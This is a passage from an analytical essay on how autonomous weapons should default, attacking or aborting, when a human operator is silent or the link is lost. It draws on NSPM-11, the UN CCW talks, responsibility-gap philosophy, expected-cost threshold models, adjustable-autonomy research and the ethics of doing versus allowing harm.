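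The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when necessary. A drone that has lost its link would fail this test if the correction has to come before impact, but it might pass if changing the software before the next mission is enough. The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier therefore could not change a default from attack to abort in a software update on its own.

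The Pentagon is expanding its drone forces without waiting for a revised directive. A memo of 30 November scheduled a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin initial operations on 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The UN talks

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. After three years of drafting, a group of governmental experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contains elements of a possible agreement but leaves open whether that agreement should be legally binding.

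An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Under that wording, a weapon that needs approval for every shot would not count as autonomous, but a weapon under a veto scheme probably would, even with a person watching, because it can complete the attack if the person does nothing.

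The draft before the experts in their last week dealt with human control in paragraph 36. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists its main components:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether the use of the weapon is lawful
- limits on the type of target, the time, the area, the scale and the number of engagements
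- assurance that only a human can change the weapon's target and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

The last two apply to a lost link. A drone that switched from the approved truck to a different vehicle after losing contact would seem to break the rule that only a human can change its target. A drone that nobody could reach would also be hard to deactivate, unless it could shut itself down or someone could shoot it down. But an off switch that works for only one second before impact meets the description, even though it leaves the operator too little time to decide whether to use it and so gives them almost no control. The list also includes no default action for when a supervisor does not respond.

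States already disagree about how much the draft text requires. Turkey said that its references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant, direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript. On that interpretation, a commander who set the limits before launch could have exercised enough control even if nobody could stop the weapon later. Human Rights Watch supported the draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted it to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC wanted the same prohibition and regretted that the drafters had removed an earlier restriction limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

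The CCW's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to develop an agreement. Most states favoured binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". The experts may recommend a binding protocol at the end of the two years, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters this was still possible, according to Anews. Campaigners called the mandate watered down.

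Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons in the meantime. So until late 2028 at the earliest, any legal rule about a weapon's default action will have to come from general duties, such as those in Article 57, or from national law and policy.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Suppose a weapon under a veto scheme kills a family, and the operator did not veto the strike. The state can be held responsible, because Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do. It is harder to hold an individual responsible. The Protocol makes attacking civilians a grave breach only if someone does it wilfully, and an operator who missed a prompt did not intend to attack anyone. Article 86 covers breaches that result from "a failure to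 act when under a duty to do so". Failing to veto can therefore be a breach of duty, but only if the operator was required to intervene and had a real chance to do so.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap* in 2004. People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they understand and control it. If a machine learns from experience and changes its own rules, neither its maker nor its user may be able to predict its behaviour, so Matthias argued that it would be unfair to hold either responsible.

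Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they could not control what it learned. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose those victims. The aircraft cannot suffer, so punishing it would achieve nothing. Sparrow concluded that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody could be responsible for the deaths it causes, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war.

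A common reply to Sparrow's argument is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they could not predict the exact result. A commander who sends an unpredictable weapon over a town is reckless for taking that risk. Sparrow's argument is more persuasive when the commander had good reason to trust the weapon and it failed in a way nobody foresaw.

The default action is predictable. Software may learn to recognise trucks in ways that nobody understands, but a person decided that the weapon would fire after ten seconds without a response from the operator. There may be a responsibility gap when the classifier makes a strange mistake, but someone is still responsible for the choice to attack when nobody has checked the classifier's output.

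In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish identified a different problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, even though they had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel led operators to think a valve had closed. The light showed only that the plant's controls had sent the command to close it, but early accounts still put much of the blame on the operators.

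There may be nobody to blame for a strike, which is called a responsibility gap, or the blame may fall on the wrong person, which is called a moral crumple zone. The Patriot accidents of 2003 could have been an example of either, since an Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director near Karbala but in the end nobody was punished.

### The operator, the commander and the designer

Suppose one operator is supervising eight loitering munitions, each with a ten-second veto window, and all eight propose an attack at once. The operator stops two attacks. The other six go ahead when their windows close, and one of the munitions hits a family car. The log would read "no veto received", which makes it look as though the operator let the attack happen, even though they had an average of only 1.25 seconds for each target.

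It would be fair to blame the operator if they had seen the prompt, had enough time to judge it, had information that revealed the error, and knew that the attack would go ahead unless they responded. If only one munition had proposed a strike, and its camera had shown children beside the car for ten seconds while the operator read messages, the operator would have failed in a clear duty. With eight proposals open, blaming the operator would make them a moral crumple zone. An operator who looked but deferred to a mistaken proposal that the machine had presented with high confidence falls between these cases, and how much blame they deserve depends partly on whether they had been trained to question the machine.

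The commander chose the veto scheme and assigned eight munitions to one person, and could have foreseen that several proposals might arrive together. That makes the commander a better candidate for blame. However, the Protocol's rules on command responsibility may not cover this choice, because they mainly concern superiors who fail to prevent or punish breaches by their subordinates. A munition is not a subordinate, and the overloaded operator may not have committed a breach. A case against the commander would have to rest on the commander's own duty to take precautions when planning the attack.

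The commander has a better defence if the manual stated that one operator could safely supervise eight munitions, because the people who designed and tested the system are responsible for that claim. The designer may have set the decision time at ten seconds based on tests in which rested operators judged one target at a time. If the manual disclosed this, the commander knowingly went beyond the tested conditions. If the designer knew about the limitation and left it out, much of the responsibility moves back to the designer.

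In practice "the designer" may be a contractor's software team working to a requirement that a government office wrote and a test agency approved. Each can point to another's decision, so nobody may answer for the family's death even though every part of the failure was foreseeable. This gap comes from the division of work, and an organisation can close it, unlike the one Matthias described. It can require a named official to sign for the timer, the default action and the number of weapons per operator, with a record of the test conditions. States that have joined the Protocol could do this when they review whether a new weapon would be lawful to use, which Article 36 already requires.

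Commanders also answer for failing to stop an incoming attack, although the Protocol contains no general duty to attack a lawful target. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and did not fire. The Navy relieved the captain, Glenn Brindel, of command and reprimanded him. The next year, it did not discipline Captain Rogers of the Vincennes for shooting down Flight 655. The cases differ in many ways, but an officer who compared them might conclude that failing to fire is more dangerous to a career than firing at the wrong target, and set the ship's weapons to fire more readily.

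## Choosing the default by expected cost

One way to choose the default action is to compare the expected harm of attacking when the operator does not respond with the expected harm of aborting, and pick the less harmful action. This is more defensible than choosing out of fear for a career. The earlier model for the length of the decision window assumed that the weapon attacks if the operator does not respond, and this comparison tests whether it should.

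### The threshold rule

As before, p is the chance that the target is right. A weapon that attacks does harm only if the target is wrong, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × W. A weapon that aborts does harm only if the target is right, so its expected harm is p × M. Attacking is better when

(1 − p) × W < p × M

Adding p × W to both sides gives W < p × (W + M), and dividing by W + M gives the threshold:

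p > W / (W + M)

Only the ratio of W to M matters. The ratios in this table are illustrative.

| Case | W/M | Attack only if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Missile closing on a ship | 1/100 | about 1% |
| Aircraft that is either an attacker or an airliner | 1 | 50% |
| Vehicle that may carry civilians | 10 | about 91% |

The first ratio would fit a ship that could lose 200 sailors to a missile, if the contact must be either a missile or a friendly jet with a crew of two. A threshold of 1 percent would allow about 100 wrongful shots for every real missile, killing 200 aircrew to save 200 sailors. If the contact could instead be an airliner with 200 people on board, the ratio is 1 and the threshold rises to 50 percent. A ship therefore needs a different default near a civil air route than in an empty ocean.

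M should include only harm that the attack would prevent. If the ship's gun stops half the missiles it fires at, M halves and the threshold rises from 1 to 2 percent. If there is an 80 percent chance of striking an escaped vehicle later, M falls to a fifth of its value, which raises W/M from 10 to 50 and the threshold to 98 percent.

Some combat aircraft already have a system that warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then takes control and climbs if the pilot doesn't respond (Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*). An unnecessary climb usually does little harm, while a missed one can kill the pilot, so the system's threshold for acting is very low.

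### Silence as evidence

When the window closes, the weapon should not use its original estimate of p, because the operator's silence may have changed it. Let a be the chance that the operator approves a right target in time, and v the chance that the operator rejects a wrong one in time. Suppose for now that the operator never approves a wrong target or rejects a right one. Silence then follows a right target with probability 1 − a and a wrong one with probability 1 − v. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the target is right after silence:

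p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − v)]

Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposals are right (p = 0.9) and the operator rejects half of the wrong ones (v = 0.5). Under a veto scheme the operator has no reason to approve anything, so a = 0. The operator leaves all 900 right proposals and 50 of the 100 wrong ones unanswered, so 95 percent of the unanswered proposals are right.

Now suppose the console prompts the operator for a yes or a no, and the operator approves 90 percent of right targets in time. Then 90 right targets and the same 50 wrong ones go unanswered, so the chance that an unanswered target is right falls to 64 percent. If the link fails before any proposal reaches the operator, a and v are both 0 and the chance stays at 90 percent.

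| Situation | Chance that the target is right after silence | Expected harm of attacking | Expected harm of aborting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto scheme | 95% | 0.53 M | 0.95 M |
| Prompt for yes or no | 64% | 3.57 M | 0.64 M |
| Lost link | 90% | 1.00 M | 0.90 M |

The last two columns assume that W is 10 times M. With these invented numbers, only silence under the veto scheme passes the 91 percent threshold. After a lost link, attacking and aborting have nearly equal expected harm. After an unanswered prompt, attacking would do more than five times the expected harm of aborting. For the ship, where the threshold is 1 percent, firing has the lower expected harm in all three cases.

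Silence is evidence that the target is wrong whenever a is greater than v. An operator who usually approves right targets promptly but has not approved this one may have seen a reason to doubt it.

The argument for attacking under the veto scheme depends on an attentive operator. With p at 0.9 and W/M at 10, the operator has to stop more than 10 percent of wrong attacks for silence to justify an attack. If overload reduces that share to 5 percent, the chance that the attack is right after silence is 90.5 percent, and the weapon should abort. This is one reason a system needs to detect what caused the silence.

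The rule finds the better default for a given scheme, but it does not show which scheme is better. Over the 1,000 proposals, the veto scheme with an attack default carries out 50 wrongful engagements, which cost 500 M. The yes-or-no prompt with an abort default misses 90 right targets, which cost 90 M. The prompt does better because it gets an explicit answer to most proposals. But if automation bias led the operator to approve 40 of the 50 proposals to attack wrong targets that would otherwise have gone unanswered, the prompt's cost would rise to 490 M, close to the veto scheme's 500 M.

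### When to ask, wait or act alone

The threshold rule compares only attacking with aborting, but many weapons can also wait. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, worked out when a software agent should ask a person, gain more time or decide alone.

Their test case was an office assistant called Friday. In the second half of 2000, ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California each had a Friday agent, which told colleagues whether its user would reach a meeting on time. In the first version, an agent that asked its user a question waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute time-out, after which the agent acted on its own. One agent then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did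 not want to give.

The replacement used a model with four inputs:

- how good a decision the person and the agent are each likely to make
- how likely a reply is at each moment
- how much harm waiting does
- what it costs to postpone the deadline, and how much time this gains

The model calculates the expected value of whole sequences of actions, such as asking, postponing the meeting, asking again and then acting alone. The agent should take the decision back once the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's judgement over its own. If the cost of waiting grows at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays constant, this may never happen, and the agent should leave the decision with the person.

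The best sequence varied with the situation. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting alone had a value of 14.8 in the model, asking and waiting indefinitely had a value of −277, and asking and then acting had a value of 41.9. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth no more than acting alone. Postponing helped most when a reply was neither very likely nor very unlikely. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated their serious early mistakes after the change.

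The model assumes that a user who answers is right, but a weapon operator can mistakenly approve an attack on a bus. Its formula for asking and then acting also keeps the same estimate of the quality of the agent's own choice when the user doesn't reply, although the figures for the yes-or-no prompt show how much difference silence can make. The researchers knew roughly how long their users took to reply, from about five minutes in the office to an hour on a handheld device, but there is no such record for a crew in its first battle.

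The treatment of waiting does apply to weapons. A loitering munition can give its operator more time to decide by circling, and how long it should circle depends partly on the default action. If the default is to abort, a vehicle that escapes during the wait adds no loss, because aborting would have let it go anyway. The munition should therefore keep waiting for the operator's decision until its battery runs low or it is needed for another task. If the default is to attack, each minute of waiting risks losing a target that the munition would otherwise have hit.

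A later paper, *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004), extended the approach to groups of many drones and a few people. A software agent moves around the group until it gets a person's input or makes the decision itself. A weapon network could use a similar method to find a second operator when the first does not respond, although the paper presents only initial results.

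### Inagaki's model of aborted take-offs

When an airliner's engine fails during take-off, the pilot cannot wait to decide. Below a speed called V1, the pilot should brake and abort. At or above V1, the pilot should continue the take-off and then make an emergency landing, because braking could send the aircraft off the end of the runway. The crew has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what it means, decide and begin to brake.

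Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, models this decision using probabilities. In the model, the engine alert may be false, and the pilot may judge it correct, judge it false or hesitate. The possible losses are an inappropriate lift-off followed by an emergency landing, an unnecessary abort, and an overrun after braking too late. Inagaki compares the expected loss when the pilot decides with the expected loss when a computer does.

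| When the alert comes | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot, even if the pilot may be slow or mistaken |
| Near V1, with time for a pilot who does not hesitate | Depends on the circumstances |
| So near V1 that only the computer can brake in time | Depends on the circumstances |
| So near V1 that neither can brake in time | The computer |

Inagaki concludes that designers should neither automate the decision fully nor always leave it to the pilot. The model's default for a pilot who hesitates is to treat the alert as false, which in all four phases has an expected loss no greater than treating it as true.

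Better displays are a partial alternative to giving the computer authority. An "engine failure" message means "abort" before V1 and "continue" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. If the display shows "Go" or "Abort" instead, the pilot and the computer do equally well in the model's last phase. But in a flight simulator, some pilots with full authority overran the runway even with this display. Inagaki reports no overruns when the computer could take over.

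In the last phase, the aircraft should continue whether or not the engine has failed, so the computer must measure the aircraft's speed but does not have to determine whether the alert is true. A weapon's best action, by contrast, usually depends on what the target is. The ship with a 1 percent threshold comes closest to the last phase, because firing is better for almost any plausible value of p. The vehicle is more like an alert far below V1, because there is still time and the best action depends on an uncertain judgement that a person may make better.

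The model also does not include an enemy who sends false alerts. In the model, both kinds of error endanger the same passengers, but a weapon's errors can endanger different groups, so an average loss may not show who bears the risk.

Another model, in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012), compares a second warning with direct action. A car's computer detects that the vehicle ahead is braking hard and that the driver has done nothing. A warning prevents an accident only if the computer reads the situation correctly and the driver responds. Automatic braking doesn't need the driver's response, so it prevents more accidents. For example, if the computer is right 90 percent of the time and drivers respond to 70 percent of warnings, warnings prevent 63 percent of the accidents and automatic braking prevents 90 percent.

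But if the computer misreads a safe road, sudden braking may cause a rear-end collision, whereas a false warning is a nuisance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest reducing such errors by letting the computer gather evidence until the latest possible moment. For a weapon, a mistaken action is far worse than an unnecessary alert, so their argument for letting the machine act applies much more readily to the ship than to the vehicle.

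People may also resist such an arrangement. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) thought machine authority was necessary for safety in some urgent cases but did not assume that people would accept it.

### Putting W and M on one scale

A commander can use the rule without assigning exact values to a dead family, a lost ship or an escaped truck. Starting from p, the commander can calculate the cost ratio at which the best default changes, p / (1 − p), and then judge only whether the actual ratio is higher or lower. This makes it easier in practice to compare such different losses, but whether anyone may trade them against each other at all is an ethical question.

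In the earlier example, the break-even ratio after the operator's silence is 18 for the veto scheme, 9 for the lost link and 1.8 for the yes-or-no prompt. A commander who lets a drone attack after losing its link is acting as if a wrongful engagement were less than nine times as bad as a missed one. Someone who cannot put a number on either harm may still be sure that hitting a family is more than nine times as bad as losing a truck. Any default implies a judgement about how much worse one harm is than the other, even if nobody estimates it.

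The method is least useful near the boundary. With a lost link, the default changes between ratios of 8 and 10, and no commander can estimate the ratio that precisely. Similarly, when Scerri and colleagues varied the weights in their model, the agents' behaviour barely changed near the values in use but changed abruptly elsewhere. A designer should therefore try a range of ratios and treat the calculation as inconclusive if the default changes within it.

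Fixed limits can also override the calculation. Users of the office assistant could forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, and the software then found the best plan that did not include them. A commander could likewise forbid any attack within 500 metres of a hospital when the operator has not answered, however high p is.

### Overstated confidence

An error in the estimate of p can lead to the wrong default. Suppose the software reports a 95 percent probability that a vehicle is military, but only 80 percent of vehicles with that score are military. At a W/M of 10, the rule recommends attacking, with an apparent expected harm of 0.5 M. The true expected harm is 2 M for attacking and 0.8 M for aborting.

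As with the length of the window, the weapon's record is a safer source for p than its own score, but a short record is weak evidence. If the true success rate were only 91 percent, the software would still identify 32 vehicles in a row correctly about 5 percent of the time. A commander would need at least 32 correct identifications in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate was above the threshold. Until then, aborting is the safer default for the vehicle.

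Tests can just as easily overstate the chance that operators will catch a wrong target, because crews in combat may be more tired than the test participants.

A wrong value of W is the bigger danger for the ship. In 2003, nine of the Patriots' 11 engagements were correct, a rate far above a 1 percent threshold, so the rule would have approved both mistaken shoot-downs. A threshold that low gives aircraft almost no protection, and commanders should use it only where few aircraft are flying.

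### Opponents who learn the default

An enemy who learns a weapon's default can change both p and W. Neither the office assistant nor the take-off model involves such an opponent.

The 90 percent figure for a lost link assumes that links fail equally often near military and civilian vehicles. If the enemy mounts jammers on its military vehicles and links fail twice as often near them, a lost link is evidence that the target is military, and p rises to 95 percent. The attacker may then switch the default to attack. An enemy who wants to provoke an attack on civilians could respond by jamming civilian traffic instead. If links then fail twice as often near civilian vehicles, p after a lost link falls to 82 percent, and attacking by default does more than twice the expected harm of aborting.

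An enemy can exploit the ship's default more cheaply with decoys. At first, firing at a decoy only wastes an interceptor, so W is small. But if the ship has one interceptor left and a real missile is certain to follow, firing at a decoy leaves it undefended. W is then about as large as M, and the threshold rises from 1 percent to 50 percent.

These examples are a reason to recalculate the default, since one fitted to last month's battles may be wrong once the enemy has reacted to it. Commanders can estimate p for the most damaging response the enemy could make, and change the default between missions. They can also keep the default secret from the enemy, although their own operators have to know it. Choosing the default at random would be the hardest policy to predict, but the weapon would then sometimes attack when its estimate favoured aborting.

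## The ethical arguments for aborting and for proceeding

A calculation of expected harm measures a family killed by a force's own drone and a crew killed by an enemy missile on the same scale. Many people reject this. Some hold that a force needs a stronger reason to kill than to let an enemy kill. Others hold that a weapon should not kill anyone unless a person has decided on the attack. If either group is right, an attack can be wrong even when aborting it would be expected to cause more harm.

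The argument for aborting when no answer comes combines three claims:

- A killing is permanent, while a force can often repeat a missed attack.
- Killing requires a person's actual decision, and silence is not a decision.
- Doing harm is worse than allowing the same harm.

### A second chance to attack

When it is unclear whether an attack is right, aborting has the advantage that the operator can still decide later whether to attack. A loitering munition that turns away from a truck can come back ten minutes later, or another munition can take its place. If it hits the truck and the driver turns out to be a farmer, nobody can correct the mistake.

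Aborting an attack is the reversible choice only if a second attack could come before the harm that the first was meant to prevent. If a ship's gun holds fire on an incoming missile, the crew cannot try again later, and the sailors' deaths will be as permanent as those of anyone the gun might have hit by mistake. A drone that loses a rocket launcher may find it again an hour later, but by then the launcher's rockets may have killed the soldiers in a barracks.

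The expected-cost comparison already accounts for the possibility of a later strike, so a commander who also prefers aborting because it is reversible counts that advantage twice.

### Silence as a decision

Oktenli's main argument for aborting, made in his June 2026 Modern War Institute article, is that a weapon has in practice acted without authority if it attacks by default and finishes before its supervisor can intervene. The commander, he writes, "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". This is the reason for his wait-then-abort rule, which he sums up as "pause before consequence and fail toward inaction".

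However, silence sometimes expresses a decision. If the chair of a meeting asks whether anyone objects, members who stay silent have agreed, provided they heard the question, knew that silence would count as agreement, and had the time and freedom to object. An operator under a veto scheme can meet all these conditions. For example, someone who watches a tank on the screen for 30 seconds with a thumb beside the stop button, and lets the countdown finish, has decided to attack it.

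An operator who has fainted, or who never saw the proposal because the link failed, has not decided anything. Suppose that 95 of 100 unanswered proposals went to attentive operators who wanted the attack to go ahead. A rule that treats silence as approval carries out the 95 attacks that operators wanted, but it also carries out five that no operator chose.

### Prior authorisation as consent

The usual reply is that a person did decide, but earlier. A commander who authorised attacks on tanks in a certain valley before noon may have decided more carefully than an operator could in ten seconds.

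Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, develops this reply in *Meaningful Human Command* by comparing the commander to a patient. In an advance care directive, patients record which treatments they would accept or refuse if they became unable to decide. Devitt proposes a similar "advance control directive" for weapons that will act when nobody can intervene. The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. Simulations would replay fast engagements slowly enough for the commander to follow each step, and shorten slow missions, such as weeks of undersea surveillance, enough for people to watch attentively. The directive would state the authorised missions and their limits, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for each function, and what records the weapon must keep.

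Devitt wants the decision made before the battle because training can speed up quick reactions but not reflective reasoning. She holds that a directive, like medical consent, is valid only if the person giving it was free, well informed and capable of judging. For example, a commander whose staff hid the weapon's test failures has not validly authorised its use. Sustained discussion with experts gives a directive more weight than a single conversation does.

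Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. She cites evidence that care directives often have no link to the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and it is hard to discuss every possibility in advance. She responds that designers may be able to limit a machine to a few functions that people can plan for, and that the machine will not deviate from what was agreed. That consistency is also a drawback, because a human deputy who found a school bus beside the target could reconsider the order.

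A patient also authorises what happens to their own body, whereas a commander authorises an attack on other people, who have not consented to it. Devitt considers a related objection, that the commander takes no physical risk, and replies that the commander still risks blame and psychological harm. Those risks may make the commander more careful, but they do not give people in the target area a say. Prior authorisation can show who decided on the attack, but not that the attack was permissible. Devitt argues that any autonomous weapon whose use is justified should have a directive, but she leaves open which uses are justified.

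A directive can cover more than the exact events its author pictured. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 1 percent risk of death has accepted that risk without expecting to die. Similarly, a commander can knowingly accept that one attack in a hundred will hit the wrong vehicle. But that estimate was made for particular conditions. If a festival fills the area with buses, the weapon poses a risk the commander never considered.

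A directive also does not clearly authorize an attack when the weapon requests confirmation and the operator does not reply. The request was unnecessary if the directive already gave full permission, but if the commander wanted an operator to check each target, no reply means that nobody has done the check. The directive can state that the weapon should attack anyway, but its author must then have considered why the operator might not reply. For example, a commander who assumed that a silent operator had chosen not to reply has not approved an attack while the operator is unconscious.

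Some military writers would emphasize command more and supervision of each attack less. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on *mission command*, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation and the acceptable risk, then trusts subordinates to choose how to carry it out. Soldiers who lose radio contact continue under such orders, but they can also notice that the situation has changed, hold back, and answer for their choice. Hepworth and colleagues accept that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts.

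In the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) argues that people are always in control of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them. This sets the standard for human control too low, since a weapon that someone carelessly released over a crowded city would also meet it. Deveraux's practical proposals are stricter, requiring trained and certified staff, a full planning process before release, restrictions suited to each mission, and an investigation of every unintended attack.

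### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm. If they are right, an operator has a reason to abort when the target is in doubt. A navy whose ship's gun shoots down an airliner has killed the passengers, whereas if the gun doesn't fire and a missile hits the ship, the enemy has killed the sailors and the navy has failed to prevent it.

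Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, bases this view on rights. He argues that a person's right not to be harmed by others is stronger than their right to be helped. If others could kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would not really belong to you. On this view, a family in a car has a stronger claim not to be bombed than nearby soldiers have to be protected by the bombing.

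Critics doubt that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters, but an example used against it has little bearing on how to set a weapon's default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes the example, in which James Rachels imagines two men who each plan to drown a young cousin in the bath. One does it. The other finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought the two men equally bad. But both men want their cousin dead, whereas a commander who holds fire does not want the sailors to die.

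An objection aimed more directly at defaults is that an engineer who sets one acts whether they type "attack" or "abort". But Philippa Foot argued that the difference between doing and allowing harm is not the difference between acting and not acting. In her account, people do harm if they start a harmful sequence of events or keep it going. They allow harm if they fail to stop such a sequence, or if they remove something that would have stopped it. An engineer who types "attack" helps to start an attack that may kill a family, which would be doing harm. Typing "abort" is also an action, but it allows harm by leaving an enemy's attack to run its course.

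The objection is still right about responsibility, because a navy that sets its guns to abort by default has made a choice and must answer for it if the crew dies. Devitt likewise holds commanders responsible for inaction, and asks whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help a stranded boat.

An omission can be a way of doing harm, so an operator who stays silent under a veto scheme may be doing more than allowing the attack. Foot's example is an actor who spoils a performance by not turning up. According to *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008), the actor's absence itself starts the short sequence that ruins the show.

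An example of Quinn's is closer to the operator's position. You are taking a train to rescue some drowning people when you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to reach your destination. Quinn thinks you kill the person on the track, because the train is doing what you want it to do. He thinks you would only have let the person die if you had let the train run for some unrelated reason and would not have minded someone else stopping it.

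By this test, an operator who lets a countdown finish because they want the target destroyed has killed whoever is there, but an operator who is too overloaded to look has not. In both cases, the commander who chose the default wanted the weapon to attack, so the killing is still an act of the force.

A force that has launched a munition has a stronger duty to stop it from killing the wrong people than to protect strangers from somebody else's attack. Suppose someone poisoned a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it this afternoon. According to the philosopher Jason Hanna, the poisoner should warn that person even if they could save five others from drowning instead. Yet the poisoner may not run over an innocent person on the way to deliver the warning. Failing to warn therefore seems worse than letting a stranger die, but not as bad as killing someone now.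 Failing to abort is similar, although the force may have launched the munition for good reasons.

None of these arguments establishes how much worse it is to do harm than to allow it. If doing harm counted twice as much, a force choosing between equal numbers of deaths would need more than a two-thirds chance that it had the right target, instead of more than one half. If the rule against doing harm forbade any risk of killing an innocent person, no armed force could ever fire.

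### The argument for proceeding

The case for attacking without an answer starts with the people whom the attack would protect:

- Commanders owe protection to people under attack.
- Human operators are too slow to approve each shot.
- The targets are projectiles, or they are in an area that the commander has already assessed.
- A weapon that stops whenever an enemy jams it is useless.

A crew goes to sea under its commander's orders and depends on the ship's weapons to stay alive. The commander is therefore more like a parent than a passer-by, and a parent who only allows a child to starve is still to blame. The difference between doing and allowing harm thus matters less when the people at risk are in the commander's care.

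The duty to protect has limits. In an example from Frances Kamm, a driver is taking five people to hospital for a life-saving anti-venom and can arrive in time only by running over someone who is blocking the road. Running that person over seems wrong. A crew that fires at a probable missile differs from the driver because it risks killing bystanders rather than knowingly killing one. The duty can justify some such risks, but not firing at every contact that might be hostile.

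People are too slow for some engagements, as the ship's time budget shows. That is a good reason for them to decide earlier, but they still need to decide. Speed also makes the result depend more on the software's identification, which is least reliable in the hardest cases. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, but not in close ground combat. A child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to work out which from the context. Ramos may be too optimistic about the sky, where Patriot crews made fatal mistakes in 2003.

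An interceptor that hits a missile kills nobody, so the objection to machines killing people seems not to apply. Deveraux calls this kind of protection a generally accepted necessity and treats it separately from other autonomous weapons. For targets with people inside, Michael Carey's Lieber Institute essay relies on limits of place and time. Carey's model is the Aegis warship, whose commander chooses among doctrines for different threats and does not approve every shot. A single choice of doctrine would not suit a drone, which may cross a village, a friendly platoon and an empty stretch of enemy territory in one flight. Rules strict enough for the village would remove most of the drone's value over the empty ground, so Carey ties the rules to map cells.

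Both writers cite minefields as a precedent. This shows that armies have used weapons that attack without human approval, not that they were right to. A mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, and it can stay dangerous long after the fighting has moved on. The expiry times in Carey's scheme would stop a drone from attacking that late, but they would not help it tell people apart.

Carey also attacks the alternative. He writes that an operator who approves a machine's targets within seconds is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature", and that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is worse than none. This is a strong criticism of hurried approvals but a weaker one of aborting by default, because a weapon that aborts when nobody answers does not carry out an attack under a false signature. The force loses a target, and everyone knows that nobody approved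 the strike.

The claim that a jammed weapon is useless adds little to the other three. A weapon that attacked everything that moved might be more useful to an army, but nobody would treat that as permission to use it. Usefulness matters morally because of what the weapon would achieve, such as stopping rockets before they hit a barracks. So the commander should argue from the danger to the barracks, and that argument is only as strong as the chance that this attack would reduce the danger.

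### What meaningful human control implies for silence

People on both sides say they want to keep weapons under human control. The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the political debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments used it for years without defining it precisely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives it a precise meaning, starting from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action if they would respond to strong reasons to act differently, and if the way they reached the decision is their own.

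Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both parts to a weapon and the people around it. Their *tracking* condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. For example, the system must be able to behave differently if children are at the target. Their *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in the weapon's design or use to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

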